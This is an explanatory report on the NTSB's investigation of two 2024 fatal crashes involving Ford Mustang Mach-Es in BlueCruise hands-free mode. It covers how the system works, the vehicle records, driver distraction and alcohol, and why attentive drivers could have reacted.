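# The NTSB investigation of two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes

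## The two crashes, the driving system and the agencies involved

On the night of February 24, 2024, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a battery-electric SUV, hit a stationary Honda CR-V on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, another 2022 Mach-E hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at about 72 mph and pushed it into a stationary Toyota Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius died. Both Ford drivers had minor injuries. They had been using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered away before the impact.

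The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the two crashes together. On March 31, 2026, the NTSB (2026) announced its main conclusion that the drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. Overreliance means using an automated system without supervising it properly, or in conditions its maker did not design it for. The Board also faulted Ford's design of BlueCruise and the lack of federal standards for such systems. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026; report number HIR-26-02) gives the full account.

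### Partial automation

A partial automation system steers and controls speed, but the driver must do everything else, including watching the road for hazards, noticing when the automation has failed and staying ready to take over at any moment. Engineers also call it Level 2, after a 0-to-5 scale published by the standards body SAE International.

On the SAE scale, a car drives itself from Level 3 up. At Level 3 the system monitors the road while it is on but may still prompt a human to take the wheel, and at Levels 4 and 5 it needs no human to fall back on. A passenger in a driverless taxi can therefore read or sleep, but someone using BlueCruise cannot safely do either, because taking both hands off the wheel does not raise the system's SAE level. Ford's Mach-E manual tells owners, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Ford called BlueCruise "a convenience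 feature" in a statement that Shepardson reported for Reuters in March 2026.

### The parts of BlueCruise 1.0

Both cars ran BlueCruise 1.0, which Ford had installed at the factory, so the records from the two crashes are evidence about the first version. In December 2026, Dnistran reported in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that the latest version was 1.4. The same week, Levin reported in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that a second generation will arrive in 2027 and will still require the driver's supervision.

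The car gathers information from five radars, two cameras, satellite positioning with detailed maps, and a sensor that measures the turning force, or torque, the driver applies to the steering wheel. A mid-range radar is at the center of the front bumper, and short-range radars are at the four corners. One camera is at the top of the windshield, and the other faces the driver.

Two functions do the driving. Lane centering steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds the speed the driver has set, slows to keep a distance from a slower vehicle ahead, and returns to the set speed when the path clears. Combining these two ordinary driver aids makes a Level 2 system. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, drives a Subaru that has both. In *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, she said that she often uses the cruise control but avoids lane centering, because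 "I will get distracted."

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) can slow for a stationary vehicle, but Ford restricted this at high speed to avoid braking for signs and bridges. According to the NTSB, ACC does not respond above 65 mph to a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), from the federal vehicle regulator NHTSA, puts the threshold at 62 mph. Both Mach-Es were traveling faster than 65 mph.

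Intelligent ACC is a version of the same cruise control that also adjusts the set speed to the speed limit. It takes the limit from the map and from road signs that the windshield camera reads, and uses the camera's reading when the two disagree. The driver can set a tolerance of up to 20 mph above or below the limit, so the feature by design allows a driver to cruise at 75 mph in a 55 mph zone. BlueCruise also works with the standard version, which does not adjust to speed limits. The car's recorders do not store whether Intelligent ACC was on or what limit it had detected, so investigators could not tell from the data whether either driver was using it.

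Forward collision warning (FCW) and automatic emergency braking (AEB) operate when a crash is close. FCW shows an alert on the instrument panel and sounds a chime but does not brake, and the driver cannot switch it off. AEB applies the brakes when the driver has not reacted adequately to a hazard, or adds force when the driver is braking too gently. It acts only when combined radar and camera data indicate with high confidence that the hazard is real, whereas FCW can respond to a moving object on radar alone. The driver can turn AEB off, but it comes back on the next time the car starts. BlueCruise keeps working when AEB is off. Both systems are designed to detect moving and stationary vehicles at any speed from 3 mph to the Mach-E's maximum. The owner's manual warns about vehicles without tail lights at night but not specifically about stationary vehicles.

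Sources differ on whether forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking are part of BlueCruise. Ford sells all three in one package, Co-Pilot360 Active 2.0. TechCrunch described the two systems as separate from BlueCruise, but the NTSB's statement of cause for the San Antonio crash treats emergency braking as part of the partial automation system. A phrase like "BlueCruise did not brake" may therefore include automatic emergency braking or exclude it, depending on the source.

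The last part is the driver monitoring system (DMS). Its camera sits on top of the steering column, and its software uses the driver's eyes and head position to estimate where the driver is looking. It issues alerts when the driver's gaze has been off the road for more than five continuous seconds. Ford designed it to detect only distraction, not drowsiness or intoxication. Ford has a separate feature that infers drowsiness from uneven steering, but it works only while the driver is steering, so it doesn't work when BlueCruise is on.

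### The two modes

BlueCruise has a hands-required mode and a hands-free mode. To start either one, the car must be centered between visible lane markings, and the driver must be looking ahead and applying some torque to the wheel. The modes work differently once started, as the NTSB's comparison shows.

| | Hands-required | Hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Most roads with visible markings on both sides of the lane | Blue Zones only |
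| How the car checks on the driver | Steering-wheel torque and gaze | Gaze |
| Highest cruising speed | 113 mph | 80 mph |
| Ford subscription | Not needed | Needed |

A Blue Zone is a mapped stretch of limited-access highway (one that traffic enters and leaves by ramps) where Ford permits the hands-free mode. The lanes must fall within set widths, and the curves must not be too tight. Shepardson reports that Blue Zones cover 97 percent of US and Canadian highways that have no intersections or traffic signals.

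In the hands-required mode, the car gives a visual warning after 15 seconds without torque on the wheel, then escalates its warnings. In the hands-free mode, it doesn't check for torque and relies only on the camera to tell whether the driver is paying attention. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph while hands-free, the system automatically switches to the hands-required mode. Both cars were traveling below 80 mph, so neither of the system's speed ceilings affected their speeds in these crashes. Both were above the speed limit, which was 70 mph on the San Antonio highway and 45 mph in the Philadelphia work zone.

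Closed or narrowed lanes in a work zone usually turn off BlueCruise's hands-free mode, but the work zone itself does not. If only the speed limit drops, BlueCruise continues as before unless Intelligent ACC is on to detect the new limit.

Ford's hands-on system, Lane Centering Assist, is far more common than BlueCruise. According to NHTSA, Ford reported 2,539,962 vehicles with any of its partial automation systems, most of them with Lane Centering Assist. That total has been confused with the number of BlueCruise vehicles, which Reuters reported as 2.5 million. NHTSA counted about 129,000 Mach-Es with BlueCruise from model years 2021 to 2024.

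### Who investigates and who regulates

Two federal agencies investigated the crashes, and they have different powers. In a letter to Ford, the NTSB (2026) said its job is to determine the probable causes of accidents and issue safety recommendations to prevent others. Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident, but on the roads it investigates only significant events. A probable cause is the Board's formal statement of why a crash happened. It does not establish legal liability, which is a matter for the courts. According to TechCrunch, the Philadelphia driver faced charges including homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026.

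The NTSB does not write rules for cars and cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. It can ask Ford to change BlueCruise and ask the government to require such changes of every manufacturer, but either may decline. It also depends on cooperation during an investigation. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, Ford was a formal party to the San Antonio inquiry. Ford retrieved and decrypted the data from the driver camera's module for the investigators.

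Unlike the NTSB, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards that new cars must meet and can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Its 2021 Standing General Order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automated driving or partial automation. But NHTSA has set no performance standard for Level 2 systems, and Homendy complained at the March meeting that automakers "are left to create and test to their own standards."

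On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened its own inquiry into whether the Mach-E has a defect, starting with a preliminary evaluation that, according to the agency's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise*, covered an estimated 130,050 vehicles. On January 17, 2025, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, in which it expected to test vehicles and study how drivers cope when the system reaches its limits. By then it had concluded that difficulty in detecting stationary vehicles, at highway speed and at night, appeared to be a factor in the collisions. NHTSA (2025) sent Ford a letter with more questions on June 18, 2025, and Ford answered them that August. The inquiry was still open when the NTSB finished its work.

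### From the crashes to the report

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash on March 8, 2024, almost two weeks after it happened, from the driver's post on an internet forum for Mach-E owners. The company reported it to NHTSA the next day, and NHTSA notified the NTSB.

On April 11, the NTSB released the first official account, its preliminary report on the San Antonio crash. The report included data from the car showing that BlueCruise was in use before the crash, which the Associated Press highlighted in *Ford's Blue Cruise driver-assist tech in use during fatal accident* (2024). It also included a statement from a witness who had changed lanes to avoid the Honda and said its tail and hazard lights were off. A preliminary report on the Philadelphia crash found that the driver there was also using BlueCruise. Neither report gave a cause.

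Sources disagree about when the evidence became public. Homendy said in her prepared remarks that the NTSB had released the dockets, its public files of evidence on each crash, on June 25, 2025. TechCrunch reported on March 11, 2026 that the agency had released documents on both crashes that day, and treated their contents as new. The NTSB may have added material in March to dockets that were already open, or the date in Homendy's remarks may be a mistake. Either way, the evidence was public at least twenty days before the Board voted. Records from the driver cameras suggested that the driver in San Antonio was looking mostly at the car's central screen and that the one in Philadelphia was holding up a phone. Newspapers could therefore describe both drivers as probably distracted before the Board had ruled.

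The NTSB scheduled a meeting of its members for March 31 to decide on a report that its staff had already drafted. The official notice, NTSB's *Sunshine Act Meeting* (2026), lists that report as the only item of business. Strong, in *NTSB, NHTSA Investigating Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*, quoted the agency's announcement that members would "vote on the probable causes and safety recommendations". On March 11, Shepardson and other outlets called the meeting a "hearing", which suggests witnesses and testimony, and Shepardson wrote that its purpose was to determine the probable cause. The agenda, NTSB's *Investigations into fatal crashes between vehicles operating in hands-free partial automation mode*, names no outside witnesses. It has presentations by four staff members, four rounds of discussion, and then the proposed findings.

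The meeting took about three hours. Each member had read the draft and gone through it privately with the investigators, but they had not yet discussed it as a Board. They adopted 20 findings, a probable cause for each crash and six new recommendations. The agency published these the same day, without the reasoning behind them, in a synopsis, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), and warned that the wording might still change. The reasoning came in the finished report, HIR-26-02, which the NTSB sent on April 14 to the Secretary of Transportation, the head of NHTSA and Ford's chief executive. The report is dated March 31, 2026, the day of the vote.

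## San Antonio: what the car's records show

The Ford driver, a 44-year-old man from Houston, had been visiting a friend in San Antonio and started for home about half an hour before the crash. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. At 9:48 p.m. he was in the center of three eastbound lanes of Interstate 10, on a straight and slightly uphill stretch. The night was clear, the road was dry and lit, and there was little traffic. A 1999 Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane.

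The front of the Ford went under the back of the Honda, and the Honda's spare tire left an impression on the Ford's hood. The Honda spun, overturned and came to rest on its roof on the left shoulder, 143 feet away. Its driver, a 56-year-old man, died of head and brain injuries.

### The recorders in the car

Four sets of data from the Ford describe the trip. Each covers a different part of it, in different detail.

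The event data recorder, part of the airbag control module, stores speed, braking and similar data from the seconds around a crash. San Antonio police removed the module and retrieved data from the last five seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, the car's speed hardly changed in that time and was 74.7 mph at impact. The driver pressed neither pedal, and the steering wheel made only the small movements that keep a car in its lane. AEB was switched on but did not activate. Federal rules do not require the recorder to store whether partial automation is in use, so the police could not have learned from it whether BlueCruise was on.

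The module that processes the driver camera's images saves data only while BlueCruise is engaged, and it saved data from this crash, so BlueCruise was on. The data cover the five seconds before the impact and the one second after it. Five times a second, the module logged which zone the driver was looking at, such as the windshield or the central screen. It also saved one photograph of him from two seconds before the impact.

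The other two sets are telematics, meaning data that a vehicle records and sends wirelessly to its maker. Ford runs several telematics programs to evaluate BlueCruise, and this car was in two of them. The first, which the NTSB calls Telematic One, logs the car's speed, location, driving mode and alerts once a second on Blue Zone roads. It covered about ten minutes of the trip but stopped five and a half minutes before the crash. During those ten minutes the car switched repeatedly between manual driving, ACC and BlueCruise. Twice, as BlueCruise changed from hands-free to hands-required, the driver got a message to keep his hands on the wheel, and both times he responded by applying torque to it within two seconds.

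Telematic Two covers a random selection of cars with driver monitoring. It transmits a few values whenever the monitoring changes state, for example when the driver gets an alert. Its data for this trip run from about 25 minutes before the crash until six seconds before it. They show whether the driver was looking at the road, but not what the driver was looking at otherwise.

### The last 30 seconds

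The table lists the alerts and glances in order. The distances assume a steady speed of 74.7 mph, or about 110 feet per second.

| Seconds before impact | Distance from the Honda | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | About 3,200 feet | Alert to look at the road |
| 12 | 1,300 feet | Start of the clear view of the Honda |
| 8 | 880 feet | Alert to look at the road |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 550 to 390 feet | Looks at the central screen for 1.4 seconds |
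| 3.6 to 3.2 | 390 to 350 feet | Looks at the road for 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 350 to 175 feet | Looks at the screen for 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 175 to 130 feet | Looks at the road for 0.4 seconds |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 130 to 22 feet | Looks at the screen for 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | 22 feet to impact | Looks at the road for 0.2 seconds |

Both alerts combined a message on the instrument panel with a chime. The chime normally comes at the system's five-second limit, but if the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the system shows a silent message first and chimes at eight seconds. Telematic Two does not record which sequence occurred.

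The second alert came eight seconds before the crash, which means the driver had looked away at least 13 seconds before impact, when the Honda was not yet in view. He was still looking away when the chime sounded, and by then about a third of the time that the Honda would have been clearly visible had passed. His actions over the next three seconds are less certain. Telematic Two's last transmission, six seconds before impact, may mark the moment he looked back at the road, because the program transmits when the reading of his gaze changes.

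In the final five seconds, the driver looked at the screen for a total of four seconds and at the road for one. The NTSB gives two figures for the time he spent looking at the road. In its factual account, his three looks ahead total at most 0.4 seconds, but its analysis lists every glance, and those times add up to exactly five seconds, with one second on the road. The smaller figure is probably the longest single look, mislabeled as the total. He got no alert in these five seconds because each brief look at the road restarted the system's timer.

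The agency also calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, by adding the final four seconds to two long glances of five or eight seconds each. The sum is right, but the period is slightly wrong. An alert came 29 seconds before the crash, which means he had looked away by 34 seconds before it at the latest, so most of the first long glance fell outside the last 30 seconds. The records show that he looked away for at least 10 of those 30 seconds. The true total could well be higher, since Telematic Two would not have registered the time he took to respond to each alert as a separate glance, and no record shows what he was doing for much of the time between the alerts.

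The photograph is consistent with the glance data. It shows the driver upright, with his head against or close to the headrest and turned slightly to the right. The camera took it during the 1.6-second look at the screen, when his eyes would have been turned down and to the side, which would explain why his left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open. He was moving his eyes between the screen and the road every second or so, which means he was awake, although the photograph alone could suggest that he was falling asleep. Investigators found no evidence of fatigue. They also ruled out intoxication, based on an officer's checks at the scene, which included an eye-movement test. Texas does not automatically require toxicology tests after a fatal crash.

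### The driver's account

The driver spoke to police that night and to Ford about two weeks later, but declined an NTSB interview through his attorney. In the police conversation, which body cameras recorded, he said BlueCruise had been on. He believed a vehicle had stopped in the center lane but said he had not seen it: "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

According to Ford's notes of the second conversation, he said that he "was definitely paying attention to the road", that he had not used his phone and that he did not recall any alerts. He accepted that he might have glanced at the directions on the central screen. In its analysis, the NTSB writes that he reported "frequently glancing" at the screen, which is a stronger admission than the notes contain. The finding of distraction does not depend on that admission, because the camera module recorded the glances. The data also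 show that the car issued alerts. He may have forgotten them, or he may have been so used to the chime that he no longer noticed it.

### Whether an attentive driver could have reacted

According to the NTSB's synopsis, the Board found that the driver had "adequate opportunity to identify the hazard and initiate an evasive maneuver". This means that an attentive driver would have recognized the danger and begun to respond, not that such a driver would certainly have avoided the Honda.

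A driver approaching the Honda had a straight line of sight for 1,300 feet, which takes about 12 seconds to cover at 74.7 mph. Lamps roughly every 270 feet on the median barrier, and more along the exit ramp on the right, lit all the lanes.

It is harder to establish whether the Honda's lights were on. KSAT's *NTSB says ‘overreliance’ of a semi-autonomous vehicle caused 2024 deadly crash* (2026) reports that the Ford driver told police the Honda had no lights on. The witness from the NTSB's preliminary report, a woman driving ahead of him in a Chevrolet Cruze, supported his account at first, but in the final report she said only that she did not recall seeing any lights.

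The physical evidence conflicts with both drivers' memories of an unlit car. When the police arrived, about seven minutes after the crash, their cameras filmed the Honda with its headlights and tail lights on and one hazard light flashing. That does not prove that the lights were on before the impact, so the NTSB had a laboratory examine the bulbs. A glowing filament is hot and soft enough to stretch when a crash jolts it, and one filament in the left tail light assembly had stretched. Either the brake light or the parking light on that side was therefore on when the Ford hit, but the laboratory could not tell which. The evidence for the hazard lights is weaker, and the NTSB calls their use before the crash only "possible". The Ford driver looked at the road so briefly that his memory is weak evidence, but the other driver saw the Honda well enough to avoid it, so her memory deserves more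 weight.

Her escape is the best direct evidence that a driver watching the road could react in time to avoid the Honda. She estimated that she had been driving 65 to 70 mph in the center lane, controlling the speed herself because her car had no cruise control. She told investigators that she moved right faster than usual, without jerking the wheel, and narrowly missed the Honda. She then saw the crash in her mirror.

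Her account is also the main reason the NTSB ruled out a cut-out, in which the Ford would have been right behind her and her car would have hidden the Honda until she moved aside. In that case, even an attentive driver might have had too little time to react. She estimated that between 5 and 15 seconds passed between her lane change and the crash. The top of that range is doubtful, since she would have driven out of sight of the Honda after about 12 seconds. But even if only 5 seconds passed, the Ford driver would have had a clear view of the Honda for about that long. No device in the Ford recorded her car, so this part of the reconstruction depends on her sense of time in a frightening moment, and her estimates varied during the interview.

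A driver can see a vehicle ahead without realizing that it has stopped. At night on an empty highway, the main clue is looming, the growth of an object's image as the gap closes, which is slow at a distance. During the first six of the 12 seconds, the Honda's image would only have doubled in size, and it would have doubled again in the next three. A stationary car in the middle lane is also harder to notice because few people expect one when traffic is flowing freely. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Kosovicheva and two colleagues in which only 1 percent of the road scenes contained a hazard. People given a brief view of each scene missed 57 percent of the sudden, obvious hazards. The Ford driver's looks of 0.4 and 0.2 seconds gave him little chance of noticing a hazard he did not expect.

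A simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the agency also cites, measured how drivers respond to a hazard after looking away from the road. Each hazard appeared about 2.5 seconds before a potential collision, after the driver had looked back at the road. After glances inside the car of more than 1.6 seconds, drivers took two seconds on average to respond and crashed more often. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and did not crash. The participants were driving manually, so the study may understate the delay for drivers whose car controls steering and speed.

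These figures give a rough estimate of when it became too late for the driver to avoid the crash. If he took two seconds to respond and then braked as hard as the NTSB assumes a Mach-E can on a dry, level road, he would have needed a little over 400 feet to stop. At the second alert he was about 880 feet away and had ample room to stop, provided that he recognized the Honda as stationary. At his first recorded look at the road he was 390 feet away and probably could not have stopped in time, though he could still have slowed down or changed lanes. At his second look he was 175 feet away, and the car would have reached the Honda before he could respond. The long glance before the second alert therefore probably made the most difference, and the glances in the last second and a half made little.

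### What investigators could not establish

Nobody knows why the Honda had stopped. Its driver's blood alcohol was 0.326 grams per deciliter, about four times the legal limit in Texas. That much alcohol can make an occasional drinker unconscious, but investigators did not know how much he usually drank. He also had heart disease that could have incapacitated him, although they found no specific sign that it had. The car may instead have lost power or run out of fuel. The crack in its fuel tank was probably a result of the crash, and the car was too old for investigators to download its airbag data. They also tried to retrieve old fault codes but couldn't because the transmission was stuck in drive. In its statement of cause, the Board therefore says only that the Honda "may have been stopped" because of its driver's impairment.

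The source of the Ford driver's distraction is also not certain. The camera module's data show his eyes on the central screen in the last five seconds, but investigators have only his word that it was showing directions, because they could not read the data in the module that runs the screen. His two longer glances, which came before the alerts, could have been at anything off the road. The records of his main phone show no calls or texts in the three hours before the crash. He also had a second phone with an internet calling number owned by Google, which had supplied no records by the time the NTSB finished its report, despite several emails and multiple subpoena requests. Those records might not have settled the matter, since someone can use a phone without calling or texting. The photograph shows no phone, but his hands are out of the frame. This uncertainty justifies the word "likely"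 in the NTSB's finding that he was distracted, "likely from the in-vehicle navigation system".

The largest gap in the car's records is from the BlueCruise module, a separate unit that processes information from the road-facing sensors, which saved no data in the San Antonio crash. It should have saved whether each sensor had detected a vehicle ahead, the system's confidence level, and whether the system had classified the vehicle as moving or stationary. It should also have saved images from the windshield camera, from two seconds before the impact to three seconds after.

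Ford suggested that the module had suddenly lost the electrical power it needed to store the data. The NTSB noted that the Ford's hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived, so the car still had power. This weakens Ford's explanation but doesn't disprove it, because the module could have briefly lost its own supply while the lights kept working. The agency could not determine why the module did not store the data. In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quoted Ford as noting that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The NTSB did rule out the car's mechanical condition as a factor in the crash, but the module still failed to save crash data, which is one of its jobs.

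Investigators know that AEB did not activate, but because of that failure they have no record of whether the radar or the windshield camera had detected the Honda. They also cannot tell whether FCW sounded, since only the BlueCruise module stores that. The driver remembered no warning, but he also did not remember the two alerts to look at the road.

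## Philadelphia: what the car's records show

The BlueCruise module, which saved nothing in San Antonio, saved data from the Philadelphia crash, so investigators know what the road-facing sensors detected from two seconds before the impact onward. Some of the open questions concern the few seconds before that.

### The crash

At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a 2006 Toyota Prius was stopped in the left lane of northbound Interstate 95, about three-quarters of a mile past the Betsy Ross Bridge. According to the state police, the Prius had broken down, and the driver of a 2012 Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. They had little room to pull over because the left shoulder was 4.5 feet wide and there was no right shoulder.

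The highway had three northbound lanes and was in a long-term work zone, with a speed limit of 45 mph instead of the usual 55. All the lanes were open, though each was a foot narrower than normal, and nobody was working there that night. The weather was clear, the road was dry and the lane markings were easy to see. The stopped cars were between two street lights and got little direct light from either.

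The Ford driver, a 23-year-old woman, told police she had joined the highway at Girard Avenue, about 3.4 miles back. She said the car was in "auto drive" and she was doing no more than 64 mph. Another driver, who joined at the same place, estimated that the Ford was doing 80 mph when it passed her. The car's data are closer to the second estimate, showing 77 to 78 mph about a minute and a half before the crash and 72.4 mph at impact.

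The Ford hit the back of the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and both then struck a Toyota Corolla that was passing in the center lane. The Elantra's driver was getting out of his car, and the Prius driver was standing near its left side. The impact threw the Prius driver over the median barrier into the southbound lanes, where at least one vehicle hit him. Both men died. The Corolla's driver was unhurt.

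Data from the Elantra's airbag module show that the Ford hit the Elantra, which then hit the Prius. The module recorded an impact from behind while the Elantra was stationary with its engine idling, and the driver's front airbag deployed 0.16 seconds later. Front airbags do not normally deploy in a rear impact, so the NTSB concluded that this one deployed because the Elantra had hit the Prius. The Prius's own module recorded nothing, probably because its ignition was off. Early news reports gave a different order, including Fortune (2024), which cited the NTSB in reporting that the Ford had hit the Prius and rammed it into the Elantra.

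### The last two minutes

Ford's Telematic Two program recorded data from this trip, but Telematic One did not. The table combines the Telematic Two data with data from the car's modules. The times for the road signs are estimates that assume a steady 71 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 103 | BlueCruise on, hands-required, at 78 mph |
| 86 | Switch to hands-free, at 78 mph |
| About 60 | Sign warning of a lower speed limit |
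| About 50 | First 45 mph sign |
| 26 | Alert to look at the road, at 71 mph |
| 23 | Driver's gaze back on the road |
| About 16, 10 and 9 | Three more sets of 45 mph signs |
| 5.0 to 0 | Camera logs the driver's gaze as on the windshield |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | Sensors detect a moving vehicle |
| 0.4 | Sensors first detect the stationary Elantra |

The driver entered the work zone in hands-free mode and passed 45 mph signs at four places. She passed three of them after the alert, after the system had registered her as looking at the road again, and the car held its speed. As in San Antonio, nobody braked or steered away.

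As in San Antonio, the alert means she had looked away for five or eight seconds. Telematic Two has no later alert, so the camera did not detect her looking away for that long again.

### The Genesis

A fifth car, a 2015 Hyundai Genesis, was traveling in the left lane ahead of the Ford just before the crash. Its driver told police that she saw what she thought was a crash, swerved to avoid the vehicle in front of her and lost control. The Genesis hit the barriers and stopped about 820 feet past where the Ford hit the Elantra. The driver was unhurt, and police recorded her crash as a separate incident.

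Tire marks support her account. They begin in the center lane, just north of where the Elantra and the Ford ended up, and curve left toward the median before leading to the damaged barrier on the right. They also show that the Genesis was spinning. Its path crossed places where some of the other cars came to rest, so the Genesis must have gone through before those cars got there.

The marks do not show how long before the Ford that car went through, so investigators used the Ford's sensor data. Two seconds before impact, the sensors were tracking a moving vehicle 233 feet ahead of the Ford and 15 feet to its right. Based on its recorded speed, the Ford was 209 feet from the Elantra at that moment. The moving vehicle was therefore about 24 feet beyond the back of the Elantra and one lane to the right, where a car that had just swerved around the Elantra would be.

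Part of the 15-foot offset comes from the highway's curve to the right at that point, which makes a car ahead in any lane appear farther to the right than it would on a straight road. On a curve of the highway's original radius, this would account for about 5 feet. The lanes were 11 feet wide, so the remaining 10 feet would put the vehicle near the middle of the center lane.

The BlueCruise module logs only the lead vehicle, the one ahead in the Ford's own lane, so a car in the center lane should not normally appear in its data. The NTSB therefore interprets the readings at 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact as the last readings of a car that had been in front of the Ford and was moving out of its path. By 1.6 seconds before impact, the module was recording no vehicle ahead, although the Elantra was still there.

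The only other moving car known to have been close by was the Corolla, which does not fit the sensor data. It was only just passing the stopped cars when the Ford crashed, so it must have been well short of them two seconds earlier. The sensors do not recognize individual cars, so identifying the Genesis is an inference, but the evidence for it is strong.

### How long the driver could have seen the Elantra

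The highway curved right and passed over a slight crest. The NTSB calculated from this geometry that a driver in the left lane would have had a clear line of sight to the Elantra from at least 524 feet away. The time this distance gives a driver depends on speed. The table also gives rough stopping distances, based on the same response time and braking used for San Antonio.

| Speed | Feet per second | Time to cover 524 feet | Distance needed to stop |
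|---|---|---|---|
| 71 mph | 104 | 5.0 seconds | About 390 feet |
| 45 mph | 66 | 7.9 seconds | About 205 feet |

With nothing in the way, an attentive driver could have stopped at either speed, though with much less to spare at 71 mph.

But for some of that time the Genesis was in the left lane between the Ford and the Elantra, where it could have hidden the stopped cars. This would be a cut-out, which the NTSB ruled out in San Antonio. In Philadelphia it could neither confirm a cut-out nor rule one out, because the Genesis has already changed lanes when the module's data begin. The data don't show whether it moved over one second earlier or three. The windshield camera's images don't help either. The module saved one per second, at 120 by 160 pixels, and the earliest shows only distant lights or reflectors. Five seconds of data, the amount the car's other two modules kept, would have covered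 the whole 524 feet.

The records give a rough lower limit on how long the Ford driver had a clear view of the Elantra. The module also logged how long the Ford would take to catch up with the moving vehicle, and the NTSB used this to calculate that the Genesis was traveling at 48 or 49 mph. At that speed, it would have passed the back of the Elantra about 2.3 seconds before the Ford's impact. It did not hit the Elantra, so it must have left the lane by then. The Ford driver therefore had a clear view for between a little over two seconds and about five. The lower figure is approximate, partly because the logged distance to the Genesis did not change between the two readings, although it should have shrunk by about six feet at those speeds.

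With five seconds to respond, a sober driver watching the road could have stopped even at 71 mph. If there were only 2.3 seconds, the Ford would have been about 240 feet away, and a driver who took two seconds to respond would barely have begun to brake before the impact.

As in San Antonio, the Board found that the driver had "adequate opportunity" to react, but its reasoning here is narrower. In its analysis, the NTSB wrote that an attentive driver traveling at the speed limit would probably have had time to detect the hazard and at least begin to avoid it. It did not establish this for a driver going 71 mph. The Ford's speed also made the Genesis more of an obstacle, because the Ford was closing on it at about 22 mph. At 45 mph, the Ford would have been falling behind the Genesis, which was going 48 or 49 mph, and the Ford's driver would have had more room when the Genesis moved over.

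A car swerving suddenly out of the lane was also a warning to the driver behind it, and the Elantra's hazard lights may have been another. The Corolla's driver told police that he had seen a sedan, presumably the Elantra, stopped in the left lane with its hazard lights on. In the Ford's camera images, the Elantra's center brake light is off and its side lights look lit, but they may only be reflecting the Ford's headlights. The NTSB says in its reconstruction that it could not verify whether the rear lights were on, but in its analysis it treats them as lit. The Corolla driver's account is better evidence that they were lit than the images are.

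The Genesis driver's swerve is harder to interpret than the lane change in San Antonio. She avoided the stopped cars from the same lane, so avoiding them was possible, but she lost control doing it. Investigators did not know her speed before she swerved or how closely she had been watching the road.

### Alcohol and cannabis

The Ford driver told police she had been drinking. A trooper smelled alcohol on her breath and noted her glossy, bloodshot eyes. At the hospital she refused a police blood test, but the hospital had taken its own sample at 6:47 a.m., three and a half hours after the crash. It contained 0.126 grams of alcohol per deciliter.

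That figure needs two adjustments before it can be compared with the legal standard in Pennsylvania, which is 0.08. The hospital tested serum, the liquid left after blood has clotted. Serum contains more water than whole blood and therefore more alcohol, about 15 percent more on average and usually 10 to 20 percent, according to Ialongo and Jones (2025), in *The enzymatic analysis of alcohol (ethanol) in serum and plasma*. The NTSB divided by 1.2, at the top of that range, which gives a slightly low result:

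0.126 ÷ 1.2 = 0.105 g/dL in her blood at 6:47 a.m.

The other adjustment is for the alcohol that her body had eliminated since the crash. People differ in how fast they do this, so the NTSB used a low rate of 0.01 g/dL per hour and a high rate of 0.025:

0.105 + (3.5 × 0.01) = 0.14 g/dL

0.105 + (3.5 × 0.025) = 0.19 g/dL

The driver's estimated level at the time of the crash is therefore 0.14 to 0.19, or roughly twice the legal limit. The true level was more likely in the upper half of that range. *Comparison of Breath and Blood Alcohol Elimination Rates of Non‐Alcohol Dependent People* (Muuriaisniemi‐Skippari, Keski‐Säntti and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly 91 volunteers eliminated alcohol after long drinking sessions. The women averaged the equivalent of about 0.021 g/dL per hour. At that rate, the driver's level would have been about 0.18.

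The calculation assumes that she had absorbed all the alcohol by the time of the crash. If she had drunk a lot shortly before driving, some would still have been in her stomach, and her level at 3:16 a.m. would have been lower than the estimate. The NTSB considers the assumption reasonable for social drinking but less certain here, because cannabis can slow the absorption of alcohol.

A hospital alcohol test is also less rigorous than a forensic one. Ialongo and Jones explain that the enzyme method hospitals commonly use can give false positives, mainly in patients with organ failure or severe metabolic problems. A false positive is unlikely for someone with minor injuries, and a different laboratory also found alcohol in a sample that police obtained with a warrant.

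The police blood sample contained 0.078 g/dL of alcohol, just under the legal limit, but nobody documented when it was taken. This is consistent with the hospital's result. At the rates the NTSB used, her blood alcohol would have fallen from 0.105 to 0.078 in about one to three hours, and getting a warrant could plausibly have taken that long.

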